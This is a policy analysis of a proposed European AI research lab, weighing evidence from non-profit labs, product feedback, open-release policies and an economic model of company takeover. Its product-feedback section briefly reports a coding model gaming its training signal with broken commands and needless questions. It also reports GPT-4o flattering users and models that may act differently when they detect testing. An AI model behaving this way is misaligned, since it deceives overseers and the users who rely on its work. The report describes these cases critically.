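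Telephone companies in many other countries were also monopolies, but Gertner notes that they did not do the kind of research Bell Labs did. So protected income was not enough, and Mervin Kelly, who ran Bell Labs after the war and chose to spend heavily on long-term research, probably deserves some of the credit. But General Electric and IBM also did basic research while they had monopolies or something close to them, which suggests that protected income does help.

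The Superconducting Super Collider, an American machine, would have been much more powerful than CERN's Large Hadron Collider. Congress cancelled it in 1993, after the government had spent about $2 billion (Canelli, 2026, *Europe wants to build the biggest particle accelerator on Earth*). Congress voted on its funding every year, whereas CERN's members were bound by a treaty. This comparison is better evidence for binding commitments than CERN's success alone, but cost may also explain the different outcomes. The American project's expected cost had more than doubled, and CERN saved a lot of money by reusing an existing tunnel.

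A fairer sample would include every institute founded for a similar purpose at about the same time. Warren compared ICOT with MCC in Texas, ECRC in Munich and SICS in Sweden, all from the early and mid-1980s, and thought ICOT's achievements equalled theirs. Imec dates from the same years and, like MCC and ECRC, did research for competing companies. Of these five, imec has thrived and SICS has become part of a larger Swedish institute. ICOT, MCC and ECRC have closed, and few people now cite MCC or ECRC as a model.

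## What non-profit and publicly funded AI labs have achieved

Several AI labs already do research without having to sell a product. They are a closer match for EFAI than Bell Labs or CERN, because they need the same chips and hire from the same small group of people. All of them have far less computing power than the leading companies, and most have less money than EFAI expects:

| Lab | Money | People | Computing power |
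| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), Seattle | $152 million over five years from the US government and Nvidia, plus foundation money | About 200 | A new cluster of Nvidia B300 chips |
| EleutherAI, mostly online | Under $3 million a year | A small staff and hundreds of volunteers | Mostly donated |
| Kyutai, Paris | About €300 million from three donors | A few dozen | About 1,000 H100 chips at the start |
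| Swiss AI Initiative | CHF 20 million for 2025–2028, plus computing time | Over 800 researchers, mostly university staff | About 20 million GPU-hours a year |
| Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence | Largely government money, total unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
| LawZero, Montreal | $40 million from donors, up to C$300 million from two governments | Over a dozen at launch | A Canadian partnership, planned |
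| Alan Turing Institute, London | £100 million over five years from 2024, plus other grants | Over 400 in 2025 | Mostly shared national machines |
| EFAI, planned | €800 million over five years | Unknown | 100 million GPU-hours a year |

Four measures help compare what these labs have produced. For fundamental research, the best measure is whether other labs adopted a method, since they had little reason to do so unless it worked. Citations also show influence, but they favour popular tools and topics. The gap between a lab's models and the best models shows whether the lab can study how the most capable systems behave. Staff retention shows how much a lab's researchers value its protection from pressure to release.

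### What the Allen Institute has produced

Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen founded Ai2 in 2014. Its best-known project is Olmo, a family of language models. Most developers of open models release only the weights, but Ai2 also publishes the training data, the code and versions saved during training. According to the technology news site GeekWire, Ai2 had released more than 300 models and other research materials by March 2026, with over 33 million downloads.

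Ai2's most influential paper came before Olmo. In 2018, researchers at Ai2 and the University of Washington published ELMo, a method for representing each word according to the sentence around it. ELMo helped to show that training on plain text was worthwhile, and its paper has well over 10,000 citations. Later that year Google, which had more computing power, took the next big step with BERT, which used a transformer and worked better. BERT's paper has several times as many citations.

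Ai2's clearest recent contribution is to the training of reasoning models. In late 2024 its Tülu 3 project published a recipe in which a model attempts problems with checkable answers and is rewarded for correct ones. Nathan Lambert, who worked on the project, recalls in Interconnects' *Farewell Ai2* that it coined the term "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards". The approach soon became standard. OpenAI had already released o1, which was trained to reason using reinforcement learning, so Ai2 was probably not the first to use the idea, but it was one of the first to publish the method.

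Much of the other work consists of open versions of known methods. Olmo Hybrid, for example, combines the transformer with recurrent layers, which read text in order and keep a compact summary of what came before. According to Ai2's *Open by design* (2026), it matches earlier models with about half the training data in some cases. This is a result about architecture, which EFAI wants to study. But the Israeli company AI21 Labs had already released a large hybrid model in 2024, and Alibaba released another in 2025. Ai2's main contribution is therefore evidence that outsiders can check.

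Applications make up the rest. Ai2 has built tools that track wildlife and detect illegal fishing, and in October 2026 it released a new version of its satellite-data model. In November Google agreed to give it about $5 million, plus $1.8 million in cloud credits, for a tool that projects climate change five to 50 years ahead (Bishop, 2026, *Ai2 gets $5M from Google*). The tool will be open-source, so the public should benefit, but Google chose the starting point, a weather model that it developed itself.

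Ai2 also releases models often. Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, praised it for putting out more than 100 in a single year. A non-profit without customers still needs to show funders, recruits and other researchers that it is productive, and released models are easy to count.

Lambert's record suggests that this can make researchers cautious. He writes that none of his medium-sized projects had failed in the last few years, and wonders whether he took enough risk. The Howard Hughes investigators, by contrast, produced more failures as well as more top papers. One researcher's memory is weak evidence, but a long run of successes is what you would expect if researchers mostly chose projects they knew would work.

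### How Ai2 lost its general funding and much of its Olmo team

For most of its history, Ai2 depended on Allen and then on his estate. Its main backer is now the Fund for Science and Technology, a $3.1 billion foundation set up under Allen's instructions. People with knowledge of the situation told GeekWire that the foundation was replacing Ai2's overall annual funding with a proposal-based process. They expected future money to favour practical uses of AI over building open models. The foundation's spokesperson said that Ai2's work and mission "remain the same" and that the foundation was still developing its strategies.

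Ai2 lost several leaders around the time of the change. Chief executive Ali Farhadi left in March 2026 because he wanted to work on the largest models. Ai2's board chair, Bill Hilf, said it was "really hard to do extreme-scale model work inside of a nonprofit" and that the board had to consider whether trying was the best use of donors' money. Farhadi joined Microsoft, along with Ai2's chief operating officer and two research leaders. By May, GeekWire had counted at least ten former Ai2 staff there, including the core of the Olmo team.

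Ai2 had no customers or shareholders, and a very rich foundation paid for much of its work. Its model builders still lost their security when the foundation changed what it wanted to fund. If the foundation spent 5% of its wealth a year, it would have $155 million annually for AI, bioscience and the environment combined, so it could not have kept Ai2 at the frontier.

The $152 million award from the US National Science Foundation and Nvidia proved more durable, surviving the departures. The two agreed in August 2025 to fund five years of work on open models for science, with $77 million from Nvidia. GeekWire reported that the award would reduce Ai2's historic reliance on money from Allen's estate, and that the first computing cluster, near Austin, Texas, was running by May 2026. The award is the nearest thing in AI to EFAI's mixture of public and corporate money, at about a sixth of EFAI's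 yearly private funding. Nvidia also has an unusually good reason to be patient with open research, because it sells chips, which anyone building on the results will need.

Ai2 is still publishing. In an interview published by Ai2 (2026), interim chief executive Peter Clark said that non-profit status lets the institute work on problems that need sustained attention. Iz Beltagy, a member of the original Olmo team, has returned to lead research on the models. In late November Ai2 released Olmicro, five small models for studying how abilities develop during training. The next day it released a research agent with four billion parameters, described in *Introducing DR Tulu 2*. These are much smaller than the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 of November 2025. Olmicro is deliberately small so that researchers can afford to run many experiments with it, and its size therefore doesn't necessarily mean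 that Ai2 is retreating from large models.

### EleutherAI and the $100 million offer

EleutherAI has probably had more influence per dollar than any other AI lab. It began in 2020 as a group of volunteers on the chat service Discord who wanted an open alternative to OpenAI's GPT-3, and became a non-profit in early 2023. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *How Philanthropy Built, Lost, and Could Reclaim the A.I. Race* (2025) reports that a prominent venture capitalist promised to raise $100 million for the lab if it gave up its non-profit status, and that the lab's director, Stella Biderman, declined.

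The $100 million offer was over 30 times EleutherAI's annual budget. An endowment of that size could have paid out $4 million a year and covered all the lab's costs indefinitely, but an investment would have had to earn a return, so the lab would have had to find something to sell. Although Biderman refused the offer, foundations still ask how they can be sure that EleutherAI won't do what OpenAI did. Non-profit labs founded later, including EFAI, may have to answer the same question.

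EleutherAI has since stopped trying to build the largest open models. Its most useful work for fundamental research is Pythia, a set of models from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, all trained on the same data in the same order. EleutherAI saved many versions of each model during training, so researchers can find out when a model learned or memorised something. Pythia appeared in 2023 and has more than a thousand citations. Ai2 designed Olmicro as an updated equivalent.

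EleutherAI also maintains a program that many labs use to test language models. One of its researchers helped develop YaRN, a method that lets models handle longer texts, which DeepSeek used in V3. None of this work required a large data centre, so it is good evidence that a small lab can add to the understanding of AI, though most of it concerns kinds of models that companies already knew how to build.

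### New methods from Paris, Switzerland and Beijing

For its size, Kyutai has the best record of developing new methods. The French businessmen Xavier Niel and Rodolphe Saadé and Google's former chief executive Eric Schmidt founded it with donations in November 2023. Within a year it had released Moshi, a voice model that can listen and speak at the same time. Earlier voice assistants usually turned speech into text, wrote a reply and read it aloud, which caused a noticeable pause. Moshi processes sound directly and can answer in about a fifth of a second. The American start-up Sesame later used Mimi, Kyutai's method for compressing speech, in its own open model.

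Speech was a sensible choice because good research on it needs much less computing power than a leading language model. But the success led Kyutai to lose staff. In December 2025, three of its six founding researchers helped launch Gradium, a company that sells voice AI, with $70 million from investors who included all three of the donors who had patiently funded Kyutai's research.

The Swiss AI Initiative has more computing power, about a fifth of what EFAI expects. The universities EPFL and ETH Zurich lead it and use the Alps supercomputer in Lugano. In September 2025 it released Apertus, a model with 8-billion- and 70-billion-parameter versions, trained on 15 trillion tokens in more than 1,000 languages. The developers respected websites' opt-outs from AI training, even for pages collected before the opt-out. They also used a training method that makes a model less likely to repeat its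 sources word for word. Apertus is an open model built mainly with known methods, with some new work on how to comply with European law.

The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence is a non-profit founded in 2018 with support from the city and national governments. Its Wu Dao 2.0, from 2021, was then the largest model in the world by number of parameters, with 1.75 trillion, ten times as many as GPT-3, but few outsiders used it. The academy's BGE models, which are thousands of times smaller and help software search text by meaning, have had far more lasting use. Emu3, from 2024, is a more fundamental contribution. It handles text, images and video by predicting the next token, while most rivals used separate methods.

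The academy has also trained founders of AI companies. Tang Jie, who led Wu Dao, co-founded Zhipu, and Yang Zhilin, who worked on the project, started Moonshot. In March 2025 the United States put the academy on a trade blacklist, which restricts its access to American chips.

### LawZero's different kind of AI

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of neural networks, launched LawZero in June 2025 with $40 million from philanthropic backers, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check*. The lab wants to build a system it calls "Scientist AI", which would estimate how likely statements are to be true. It would have no goals of its own, unlike the models that companies increasingly train to act and reach goals, and could then check what other AI systems propose to do.

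LawZero's main result so far is theoretical. According to LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), the lab's July paper provides a new mathematical framework and a formal argument for the safety of a predictive AI with no hidden agenda. This is fundamental research, which a company that earns money from agents has little reason to fund. But nobody has yet shown that the approach works in a large model, and other labs have had only a few months to adopt it.

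LawZero may soon have the means to try, because Canada and Germany committed up to C$300 million (roughly €190 million) to it in September 2026 (LawZero, 2026). Soltys (2026) reports in *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany* that the money will pay for a Berlin office and a partnership on Canadian computing power. Each government gets something on its own territory. Germany is now paying for three separate searches for new kinds of AI, through LawZero, EFAI and SPRIND's contest, and may eventually be able to compare them if it decides early what counts as success.

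### Trouble at the Alan Turing Institute

Britain founded the Alan Turing Institute in 2015 as its national institute for data science and added AI to its remit in 2017. Its researchers have done useful applied work, such as contributing to Aardvark, a weather forecasting system that can run on a desktop computer. But the institute played little part in the development of large language models, and critics have asked why the national AI institute missed the most important change in the field.

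In 2024 the institute received £100 million in public funding for five years, which should have given it some security. That December, 93 of its staff signed a letter expressing no confidence in its leaders. But in July 2025, little more than a year into the award, the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, told the institute to concentrate on defence and national security, called for new leadership and suggested that its funding could depend on the changes. The chief executive, Jean Innes, resigned that September.

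Weak management may explain much of this, but the institute's structure also made it hard to manage. Many of its researchers held posts at its partner universities, which had different interests and competed for staff. The work was spread over many projects, as in the Human Brain Project, so nobody had the authority or computing power to pursue one large idea. EFAI could have the same problem if each of its seven governments insists on its own team.

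### EUROPA's free computing and private debt

EUROPA is only partly insulated from pressure to release, because it gets public computing time in return for delivering a model. The consortium won a contest that the European Commission opened in February 2026 and decided in June. According to the European Commission's *Turning strategy into action* (2026), the winner receives up to 2.5% of EuroHPC's computing capacity for one year and should train a model of at least 400 billion parameters that outperforms the best existing systems on a range of tasks. *Commission selects EUROPA consortium as the winner* (2026) adds that the model will be open-source and cover all 24 official EU languages.

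A team with one year to deliver a very large model has little room for exploration and will sensibly choose a method that already works. heise online's *400 Billion Parameter Model* lists a 355-billion-parameter model among the earlier work of Domyn, the Italian company leading the consortium. 葉 (2026) reports in *歐洲 AI 自主計畫 EUROPA 挑戰美中科技巨擘* that EUROPA's model should have about 500 billion parameters and appear in 2027. That is a moderate step up in size, and the model will probably be an open version of known methods.

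A minimum number of parameters is also a poor definition of a frontier model, as Wu Dao showed. Many large models now use a "mixture of experts" design, which uses only a small part of the model for each token. DeepSeek V3, released in 2024, had 671 billion parameters but used only 37 billion for each token. EUROPA could therefore meet the threshold with a fairly cheap model. But the contest's requirement to beat existing systems would be very hard to meet, unless the Commission chooses favourable tasks. Even so, EUROPA is ambitious for a European public project. OpenEuroLLM, another such project, describes training runs for models with 9 billion and 32 billion parameters.

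Domyn has its own reasons to hurry. According to Stanciuc (2026, *Milan's Domyn raises over $1bn Europe's largest AI round, mostly in debt*), it has raised about $1.1 billion, 90% of it in debt, to expand a supercomputer in southern Italy with close to 6,000 recent Nvidia chips. If the interest rate is 8%, which is a guess, Domyn would owe almost $80 million a year in interest. Trade reports put its recurring revenue in the tens of millions, and it wants to reach €1 billion within three years. Europe is founding EFAI to work without customers or lenders, but Domyn, a partner that has both, may have as much computing power. Its chips would provide about 50 million GPU-hours a year if they ran continuously, and they are recent enough that this could match EFAI's whole supply if EFAI's chips are like the H100.

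### How far behind the models are

The amount of computing in a training run gives a rough measure of distance from the frontier, using the rule of six operations per parameter and token:

| Model | Released | Operations | Company model that had already used more | Time between releases |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EleutherAI's GPT-NeoX-20B | February 2022 | 6 × 10²² | GPT-3, May 2020 | 21 months |
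| Apertus 70B | September 2025 | 6 × 10²⁴ | GPT-4, March 2023 | 30 months |
| Olmo 3 32B | November 2025 | 1 × 10²⁴ | Google's PaLM, April 2022 | 43 months |

The non-profits were therefore at least two to four years behind in scale, and the gap seems to have grown, though three models from three labs are too few to establish a trend. The gap in ability is smaller, because training methods have improved for everyone. Lambert still describes Olmo as far from the frontier, even among models of a similar size. He also thinks open recipes for the later stages of training, which teach a model to reason and act, are about as far behind as they have ever been.

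Retention is harder to measure because labs rarely publish figures. The ten people who left Ai2 for Microsoft were only about 5% of its staff, but they included most of those who could train its largest models. Kyutai lost half of its founding researchers in about two years. EleutherAI's employees have tripled or quadrupled their pay by moving to companies. A mission does help labs recruit. Nine of the ten researchers OpenAI first approached as a non-profit accepted much lower pay than Google or Microsoft would have offered. But a mission has been much less effective at keeping people once they are well known.

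### Why the labs trail the companies

Less computing power is only part of the explanation. The final training run for Apertus 70B took about 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations. The run for DeepSeek V3 took roughly half as many, yet V3 did much better on standard tests of knowledge, mathematics and coding. Apertus appeared nine months later, so its developers could also have used V3's published methods.

Comparing final runs leaves out the experiments that come before them, and DeepSeek may have been able to run more of these. Ai2 estimates that exploratory work can take up 82% of the computing in a training project. At that share, if EFAI spent a year's computing on one model, 18% would go into the final run. With H100 chips, that would be 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations, slightly more than GPT-4 needed.

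A different aim probably explains more of the gap between Apertus and V3. The Swiss team gave up data that other developers used and devoted about 40% of its training text to languages other than English. Neither choice counts for much on standard tests. EleutherAI no longer tries to compete on general ability. But different aims can't explain every gap, because Ai2 did want Olmo to be good at reasoning. Lambert says the team was too slow to react to reasoning models in 2025, although it had already been doing similar work. DeepSeek released its reasoning model, R1, that January.

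Olmo was behind before the departures of 2026, so they can't have caused the original gap, though they will make it harder to close. Staff departures and a shortage of computing power reinforce each other. Farhadi left Ai2 largely to work at a scale it couldn't afford, and his departure made it harder for Ai2 to use the computing power it had. For EFAI, more chips might do as much to keep ambitious researchers as higher salaries would.

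Poor management seems to have been decisive only at the Turing Institute. Ai2 and Kyutai had respected leaders and produced good work quickly, and EleutherAI managed hundreds of volunteers on a very small budget. If poor management were common in labs without customers, it should have appeared in more of these cases.

### Openness and trained people as the product

Defenders of these labs can argue that comparing their models with the best commercial ones misses their purpose. Outsiders can't see what a company's model learned from, but researchers can search Olmo's training data to check whether a surprising answer was original or copied. Ai2 lists outside studies that used its open materials to find unintended behaviour, gaps in medical knowledge and the origins of a model's reasoning. Lambert regards Ai2's best work as research infrastructure, because no single institute could ask all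 the interesting questions.

Open publication is the strongest part of these labs' record. Companies share little of their data and few of their failed experiments, as Nelson and Arrow's theory predicts. A non-profit that publishes both saves other labs from repeating the work. However, some behaviour may appear only in much larger models. Researchers can study how Olmo learned to reason, but they still have to check whether their findings hold for a model that costs hundreds of times more to train.

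The argument about trained people is also good, but it means that losing staff can count as a success. When Microsoft hired the Olmo team, Ai2 lost its ability to build large models for a while, and Microsoft gained people whom Ai2 had trained with donors' money. A government that wants skilled people in the economy could call that a success, but a European government that wants sovereignty will not if its lab's staff leave for American companies. EFAI's founders should decide which result they want before the first team leaves, since almost any outcome would meet one of these two standards.

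Non-profit and publicly funded labs have published very good tools for understanding today's models and several useful methods, but nothing yet that would make companies replace the transformer. Openness alone therefore doesn't produce a successor. This is only weak evidence against protecting researchers, because most of the labs weren't looking for a replacement and couldn't have tested one on a large model.

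### The combination nobody has tried

No lab has yet had both protection from pressure to release and frontier-scale resources, so no one has directly tested whether such a lab would produce more fundamental research. Ai2 and the others have had varying degrees of protection but too little computing power. OpenAI had donors and no products in its first years, but it created a commercial arm before it could afford frontier models.

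Two companies have come closer than any non-profit to doing frontier research without commercial pressure. When DeepSeek developed V3, a hedge fund run by its founder, Liang Wenfeng, paid for its research, so it had little need for customers. DeepSeek invented a way to reduce the memory that transformers use and a form of reinforcement learning that needs less computing power, and other leading labs adopted both. Safe Superintelligence, which OpenAI's co-founder Ilya Sutskever started in 2024, raised about $3 billion while promising to sell nothing until it had built a safe superintelligence. It published almost no research in its first year and a half, so outsiders can't tell what its freedom from selling products has achieved. DeepSeek's record supports the case for funding that doesn't depend on quick returns, but its money came from a single owner, and it still had far fewer chips than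 its American rivals.

Andy Konwinski, a co-founder of the software company Databricks, wants to build an open research centre with much greater resources. In *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, he concedes that it would not match the budgets of the largest private labs, but hopes that relative scarcity will push researchers toward new architectures. Kyutai's work on speech gives this some support, since the lab chose a problem that suited its means. But many university researchers have had even fewer chips for years, and the transformer came from Google. Scarcity may encourage researchers to think of alternatives but prevent them from testing which ones work at scale.

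EFAI would come closer to a direct test than Ai2 or Kyutai has, but on its reported budget only at the scale of GPT-4.

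## Publication, product feedback and the handover to companies

EFAI will have no products, so someone else will have to turn its discoveries into things people use. The lab can publish a discovery, license it to a company, or let its researchers start one. It will also have to judge its ideas without feedback from the millions of people who use a commercial lab's models every day.

### What companies learn from users

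*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes in detail how Meta used customers' conversations to improve the chatbot behind its AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The paper covers 15 versions of the model. Meta tested the first seven internally and released the other eight to the public from July 2024. In week-long trials with randomly chosen users, seven of those eight increased engagement. The largest gains were 8.8% in breadth (roughly, how many people chat) and 19.4% in depth (how much they chat). By the end, the model also followed instructions 84.8% of the time, up from 59.2%.

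The trials don't show how much of this improvement came from user data, because Meta did not compare the models with one trained the same way without real conversations. Nie and colleagues relied mainly on the preferences of trained annotators because users' behaviour was a noisy guide. They list five user signals but used only two to select training examples: whether someone continued the conversation within ten minutes, and whether they gave a thumbs up. A chatbot that keeps people talking longer may not do them much good.

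Coding provides a more useful signal, because programmers keep good code and delete bad code. Cursor, the maker of an AI coding tool, turns its users' reactions into training signals and can produce a new version of its Composer model every five hours. It prefers real users to simulated ones because a person is much harder to simulate than a computer. According to a summary by daily.dev, users kept the model's edits 2.28% more often after this training, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%. These gains are small but could add up over repeated rounds. The model also learned to game the training signal, sometimes issuing a broken command to avoid a penalty or asking an unnecessary question to put off a difficult edit.

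OpenAI had a worse experience in April 2025, when it withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model within days because the model flattered users and agreed with them too readily. The company had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which it later said had weakened the signal that limited flattery. User feedback had therefore helped to cause a failure that public release quickly exposed.

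A lab can get much of the benefit of product feedback by paying people to judge its model's answers. In 2022 OpenAI published InstructGPT, which it had trained on examples and ratings from about 40 contractors. People preferred the answers of a version with 1.3 billion parameters to those of GPT-3, which was more than 100 times larger. EFAI could easily afford 40 contractors. But OpenAI's contractors replaced only its customers' opinions, and most of the requests they worked on still came from those customers.

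How much EFAI loses therefore depends on what it studies. Researchers can measure without users whether a new architecture learns more from the same data, but they need users more when making a finished model reliable. CFG wants the lab to produce models that public administrations and industry can trust, and researchers who never watch an administrator use one will miss many of the ways it fails.

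### Substitutes for customers

Trials with partners, such as a hospital or a manufacturer, would give researchers realistic tasks and expert criticism. Their main limit is size. If a model makes a dangerous mistake once in 10,000 conversations, a trial with 1,000 conversations has about a 10% chance of producing the mistake at all, and a trial would need about 30,000 conversations to have a 95% chance. At a company with a million conversations a day, the mistake would occur about 100 times daily, though the company might not notice. Partners also tend to volunteer for tasks where they already expect the model to do well.

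Ai2 cheaply collected about a million real conversations for its WildChat dataset by giving people free access to ChatGPT if they agreed to let it publish their chats. EFAI could offer its own models on the same terms. But people who accept such an offer aren't typical users, and few will share confidential work.

Outside evaluators can find failures that a lab's own staff have stopped noticing, but labs can also learn to please these evaluators. Visitors to the website Chatbot Arena compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh et al., 2025) reported that Meta tested 27 private versions there before releasing Llama 4. When a lab picks the highest-scoring of 27 versions, the score partly reflects luck. Models may also behave differently when they are being tested. In Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Cursor's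 Federico Cassano says a model can sometimes work out whether it is running in a fake environment.

Customers also end weak projects by refusing to pay for them. Japan's Fifth Generation project had no such check. EFAI could replace the market test with a fixed comparison between each new architecture and a well-tuned transformer given the same data and computing power. An outside group could then repeat the most promising results. One repeat with a 70-billion-parameter model would take under 1% of the lab's yearly computing time.

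This comparison would favour the transformer, which thousands of people have spent years improving. A new design that loses on small models may still be worth pursuing if the gap shrinks as the models grow. Someone would have to decide in advance how fast the gap must shrink, or a team could defend a failing idea indefinitely.

### What an open lab would release

Le Fil IA describes EFAI as a lab for open research, which could mean several things:

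| Policy | What outsiders receive | Main advantage | Main drawback |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Open papers | Methods and results | Anyone can check and extend the work | Richer rivals can use it sooner |
| Open weights | A model they can run and modify | Research without the cost of training | Nobody can recall the model |
| Staged access | Use of the model under conditions that loosen over time | Time to find problems | Outsiders depend on the lab's permission |
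| Secrecy | Little or nothing | Protects a lead or a dangerous method | Few outside checks |

Some advocates want more than open weights. *Europe and Open Source AI* (2026) recommends that the EU make the Open Source Initiative's definition of open-source AI a minimum condition for funding. Under that definition, a developer also has to release its code and a detailed description of the training data.

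The best argument for openness is that a public lab exists partly to produce the shared knowledge that companies underinvest in, so keeping its results secret would defeat much of its purpose. Bertelsmann Stiftung's *Public AI Policy Brief* makes the related argument that the EU should support open models as a shared foundation for applications in the public interest.

Secrecy would also make hiring more expensive. In a study of job offers to new biology PhDs, the economist Scott Stern found that employers paid less, by roughly 20–30% of salary, when they let scientists follow their own research agendas or encouraged them to publish. If EFAI had to pay 25% more to researchers who couldn't publish, a €60 million annual pay bill would rise by €15 million.

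The Centre for Future Generations (CFG) accepts that openness has benefits, but argues that the European initiative should do the research "best done in-house", by which it means security-sensitive work with both civilian and military uses. It also expects the lab to attract spies and thieves. CFG's plan for a larger lab is to publish where this is responsible and restrict access where security requires it. CFG also suggests tiers of membership, so that new countries could join without seeing the most sensitive technology.

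Open weights are the clearest concern of the Centre for Future Generations (CFG). In *Beyond the Binary*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) acknowledge that open weights make new research possible and give more people access to powerful tools. But a developer can't recall a model that people have downloaded, and users can remove its safeguards with further training. CFG's *Response to the European Open Digital Ecosystem Strategy* adds that thousands of versions with their safeguards removed are already in circulation. CFG therefore wants different rules for open weights than for ordinary open-source software.

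The danger of releasing a model depends on what else is available. Anyone can already download DeepSeek V3, so a European model of similar ability would add little to what a criminal can already do. This reasoning would fail if EFAI succeeded, because a much better architecture could make a model far more capable than its training cost suggests. The lab should therefore test what each large model can do before releasing it.

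### Staged release and the limits of secrecy

OpenAI tried staged access in 2019 with GPT-2. It released the smallest version in February and the full model in November, and said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse between the two releases. Two graduate students had already published their own copy of the full model in August. Staging gave researchers nine months to study the smaller versions, but it did little to control who got the technology.

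Restricted access can end even faster. Meta offered its first Llama model to approved researchers in February 2023, and about a week later someone put the weights on a public forum. A lab can reduce this risk by keeping the weights on its own computers and letting outsiders use the model there, but then they can't inspect it fully or be sure that it will still be available next year.

An idea is harder to protect than a file of weights, because it may fit on a page and every researcher who leaves can remember it. Suppose each researcher has a 5% chance a year of joining a rival. The chance that at least one person who knows a secret joins a rival within a year is 99.4% if 100 people know it, and 40% if ten do. Restricting an idea to a small group can delay a leak, but it also stops the other 90 researchers from spotting mistakes in the idea or improving it.

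EFAI could publish papers and small models by default and give a committee 90 days to object in writing. Larger models would go to outside testers first, then to approved researchers, and to the public only if neither group found a serious danger. The founders would need to specify the grounds for an objection, because governments that want sovereign AI could otherwise use a security review to hold back results that were valuable but not dangerous.

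### Whether the lab would make AI safer

A lab with no launch date can repeat a test that gave an unclear result. It can also study why models fail without having to show that the answer will increase sales. Both advantages fit the evidence that protected scientists do more careful work. If the lab publishes its safety tests and methods, the companies can use them too.

Research meant to make AI safer can also make it more profitable. In 2017 researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind, several of them motivated by safety, published a method for training an AI system from people's comparisons of its behaviour. The method became an important part of ChatGPT, whose success in 2022 did much to start the current commercial race. The method also made language models better at following instructions and refusing harmful requests. A committee deciding in 2017 whether to publish the method would have found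 it very hard to weigh these effects.

A breakthrough in efficiency would be a more direct problem. If the computing power needed for a given level of performance keeps halving every eight months, publishing a tenfold improvement would give every lab the equivalent of 27 months of ordinary progress at once. The sooner another lab would have found the same improvement anyway, the smaller the real acceleration would be. Commercial labs could exploit the improvement most because they have far more chips.

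EFAI has far too little computing power to compete for the lead, so it could speed up the race more through its political effect than by joining it. If the founding governments present the lab as Europe's answer to the United States and China, other governments may respond by spending more on their own labs.

The balance therefore depends on which discoveries the lab makes. Better tests and a deeper understanding of failures would probably improve safety even after rivals read about them, but a cheaper way to train powerful models might not improve it unless safety research advanced just as quickly. EFAI can influence which discoveries the lab makes through the projects it funds, and it has more control when choosing those projects than after a team has made a discovery.

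### A model of when a company should take over

CFG expects the lab to hand promising work over to companies, and an internal plan that Bertuzzi saw in February 2026 was likewise meant to fill a gap in pre-commercial research and enable spin-outs. But *Academic freedom, private-sector focus, and the process of innovation* (Aghion, Dewatripont and Stein, 2008) shows why private capital may be able to take over well before it should.

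In the model, a line of research has several stages, all of which must succeed before anyone can sell a product. A firm can order its researchers to work on the next stage. In a free lab, researchers choose their own work and pick the useful line only with probability *a*. But researchers value this freedom, so a firm has to pay them more than a free lab does.

Let *w* be the wage in the free lab and *z* the extra amount the firm pays. (Aghion and colleagues use *z* for a researcher's dislike of unwanted work. The firm's premium is that amount multiplied by 1 − *a*, the chance that the researcher would have preferred something else.) If work on the useful line succeeds with probability *p*, and reaching the next stage is worth *V*, then the expected value of a stage is:

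- in the firm: *pV* − *w* − *z*
- in the free lab: *apV* − *w*

The firm is better when *p*(1 − *a*)*V* is greater than *z*. The left side is the value of keeping researchers on the useful line of research, and the right side is the higher wage this requires. Early in a project, *V* is small because so much can still go wrong, and the firm's control isn't worth the higher wage. *V* rises with each success, so control eventually becomes worth that wage.

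Take a project with four stages and a final value of 100, where *p* = 0.5, *a* = 0.6, *w* = 1 and *z* = 5. The calculation starts at the last stage and works backwards, using the better result at each stage as the value of reaching it:

| Stage | Value of success | In the firm | In the free lab | Better place |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 100 | 50 − 6 = 44 | 30 − 1 = 29 | Firm |
| 3 | 44 | 22 − 6 = 16 | 13.2 − 1 = 12.2 | Firm |
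| 2 | 16 | 8 − 6 = 2 | 4.8 − 1 = 3.8 | Free lab |
| 1 | 3.8 | 1.9 − 6 = −4.1 | 1.14 − 1 = 0.14 | Free lab |

The first two stages belong in the free lab and the last two in the firm. The whole project is worth only 0.14 at the start, so there is little room for error:

| When the firm takes over | Value of the project at the start |
| --- | --- |
| Before stage 1 | −5.00 |
| After stage 1 | −0.40 |
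| After stage 2 | 0.14 |
| After stage 3 | −0.20 |
| Never | −0.61 |

The most worrying mistake is handing the project over after stage 1. The project is then worth 2 to a firm, so a firm might well make an offer, and a lab that wanted money or a success story might accept. But a funder who expected this would have no reason to pay for stage 1.

In this example, an early handover makes a finished product more likely once the work has begun. The chance of success is 3.75% if the firm takes over after stage 1 and 2.25% if it waits until after stage 2, but the increase from taking over early is not worth the wages. When a lab or firm can choose how many researchers to hire, however, early handover can also reduce the chance of success. Aghion and colleagues give an eight-stage example where it falls from 7.8% to 4.4%, because the firm hires only about two researchers for its first stage. They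 assume that researchers in the free lab cost nothing, which favours waiting.

### How well the model fits AI

The weakest part of the model is the size of the wage gap it assumes. The firm in the four-stage example pays six times as much as the free lab, while Stern's study found a gap of roughly 20–30%. If the firm paid only 25% more, it would be the better place for all four stages. With *a* = 0.6, the free lab is useful only if the firm has to pay at least two thirds more.

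Aghion and colleagues reply that Stern's method covers only people who would consider both kinds of job, so it misses those who would never work for a firm. Firms also have to pay supervisors. In AI, companies may offer researchers five times their current salary, close to the gap in the example. But much of that difference reflects competition for a few well-known people, and a non-profit can't assume they will accept a fifth of the pay in return for freedom.

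Chips also weaken the case for the free lab, because they cost the same wherever the researcher works. Adding 2 to the cost of every stage in both places doesn't change which is better for a given *V*, but the four-stage project is no longer worth starting. EFAI's computing time may be worth more than three times its researchers' pay, so the money it saves on wages will matter less than it would in a biology lab.

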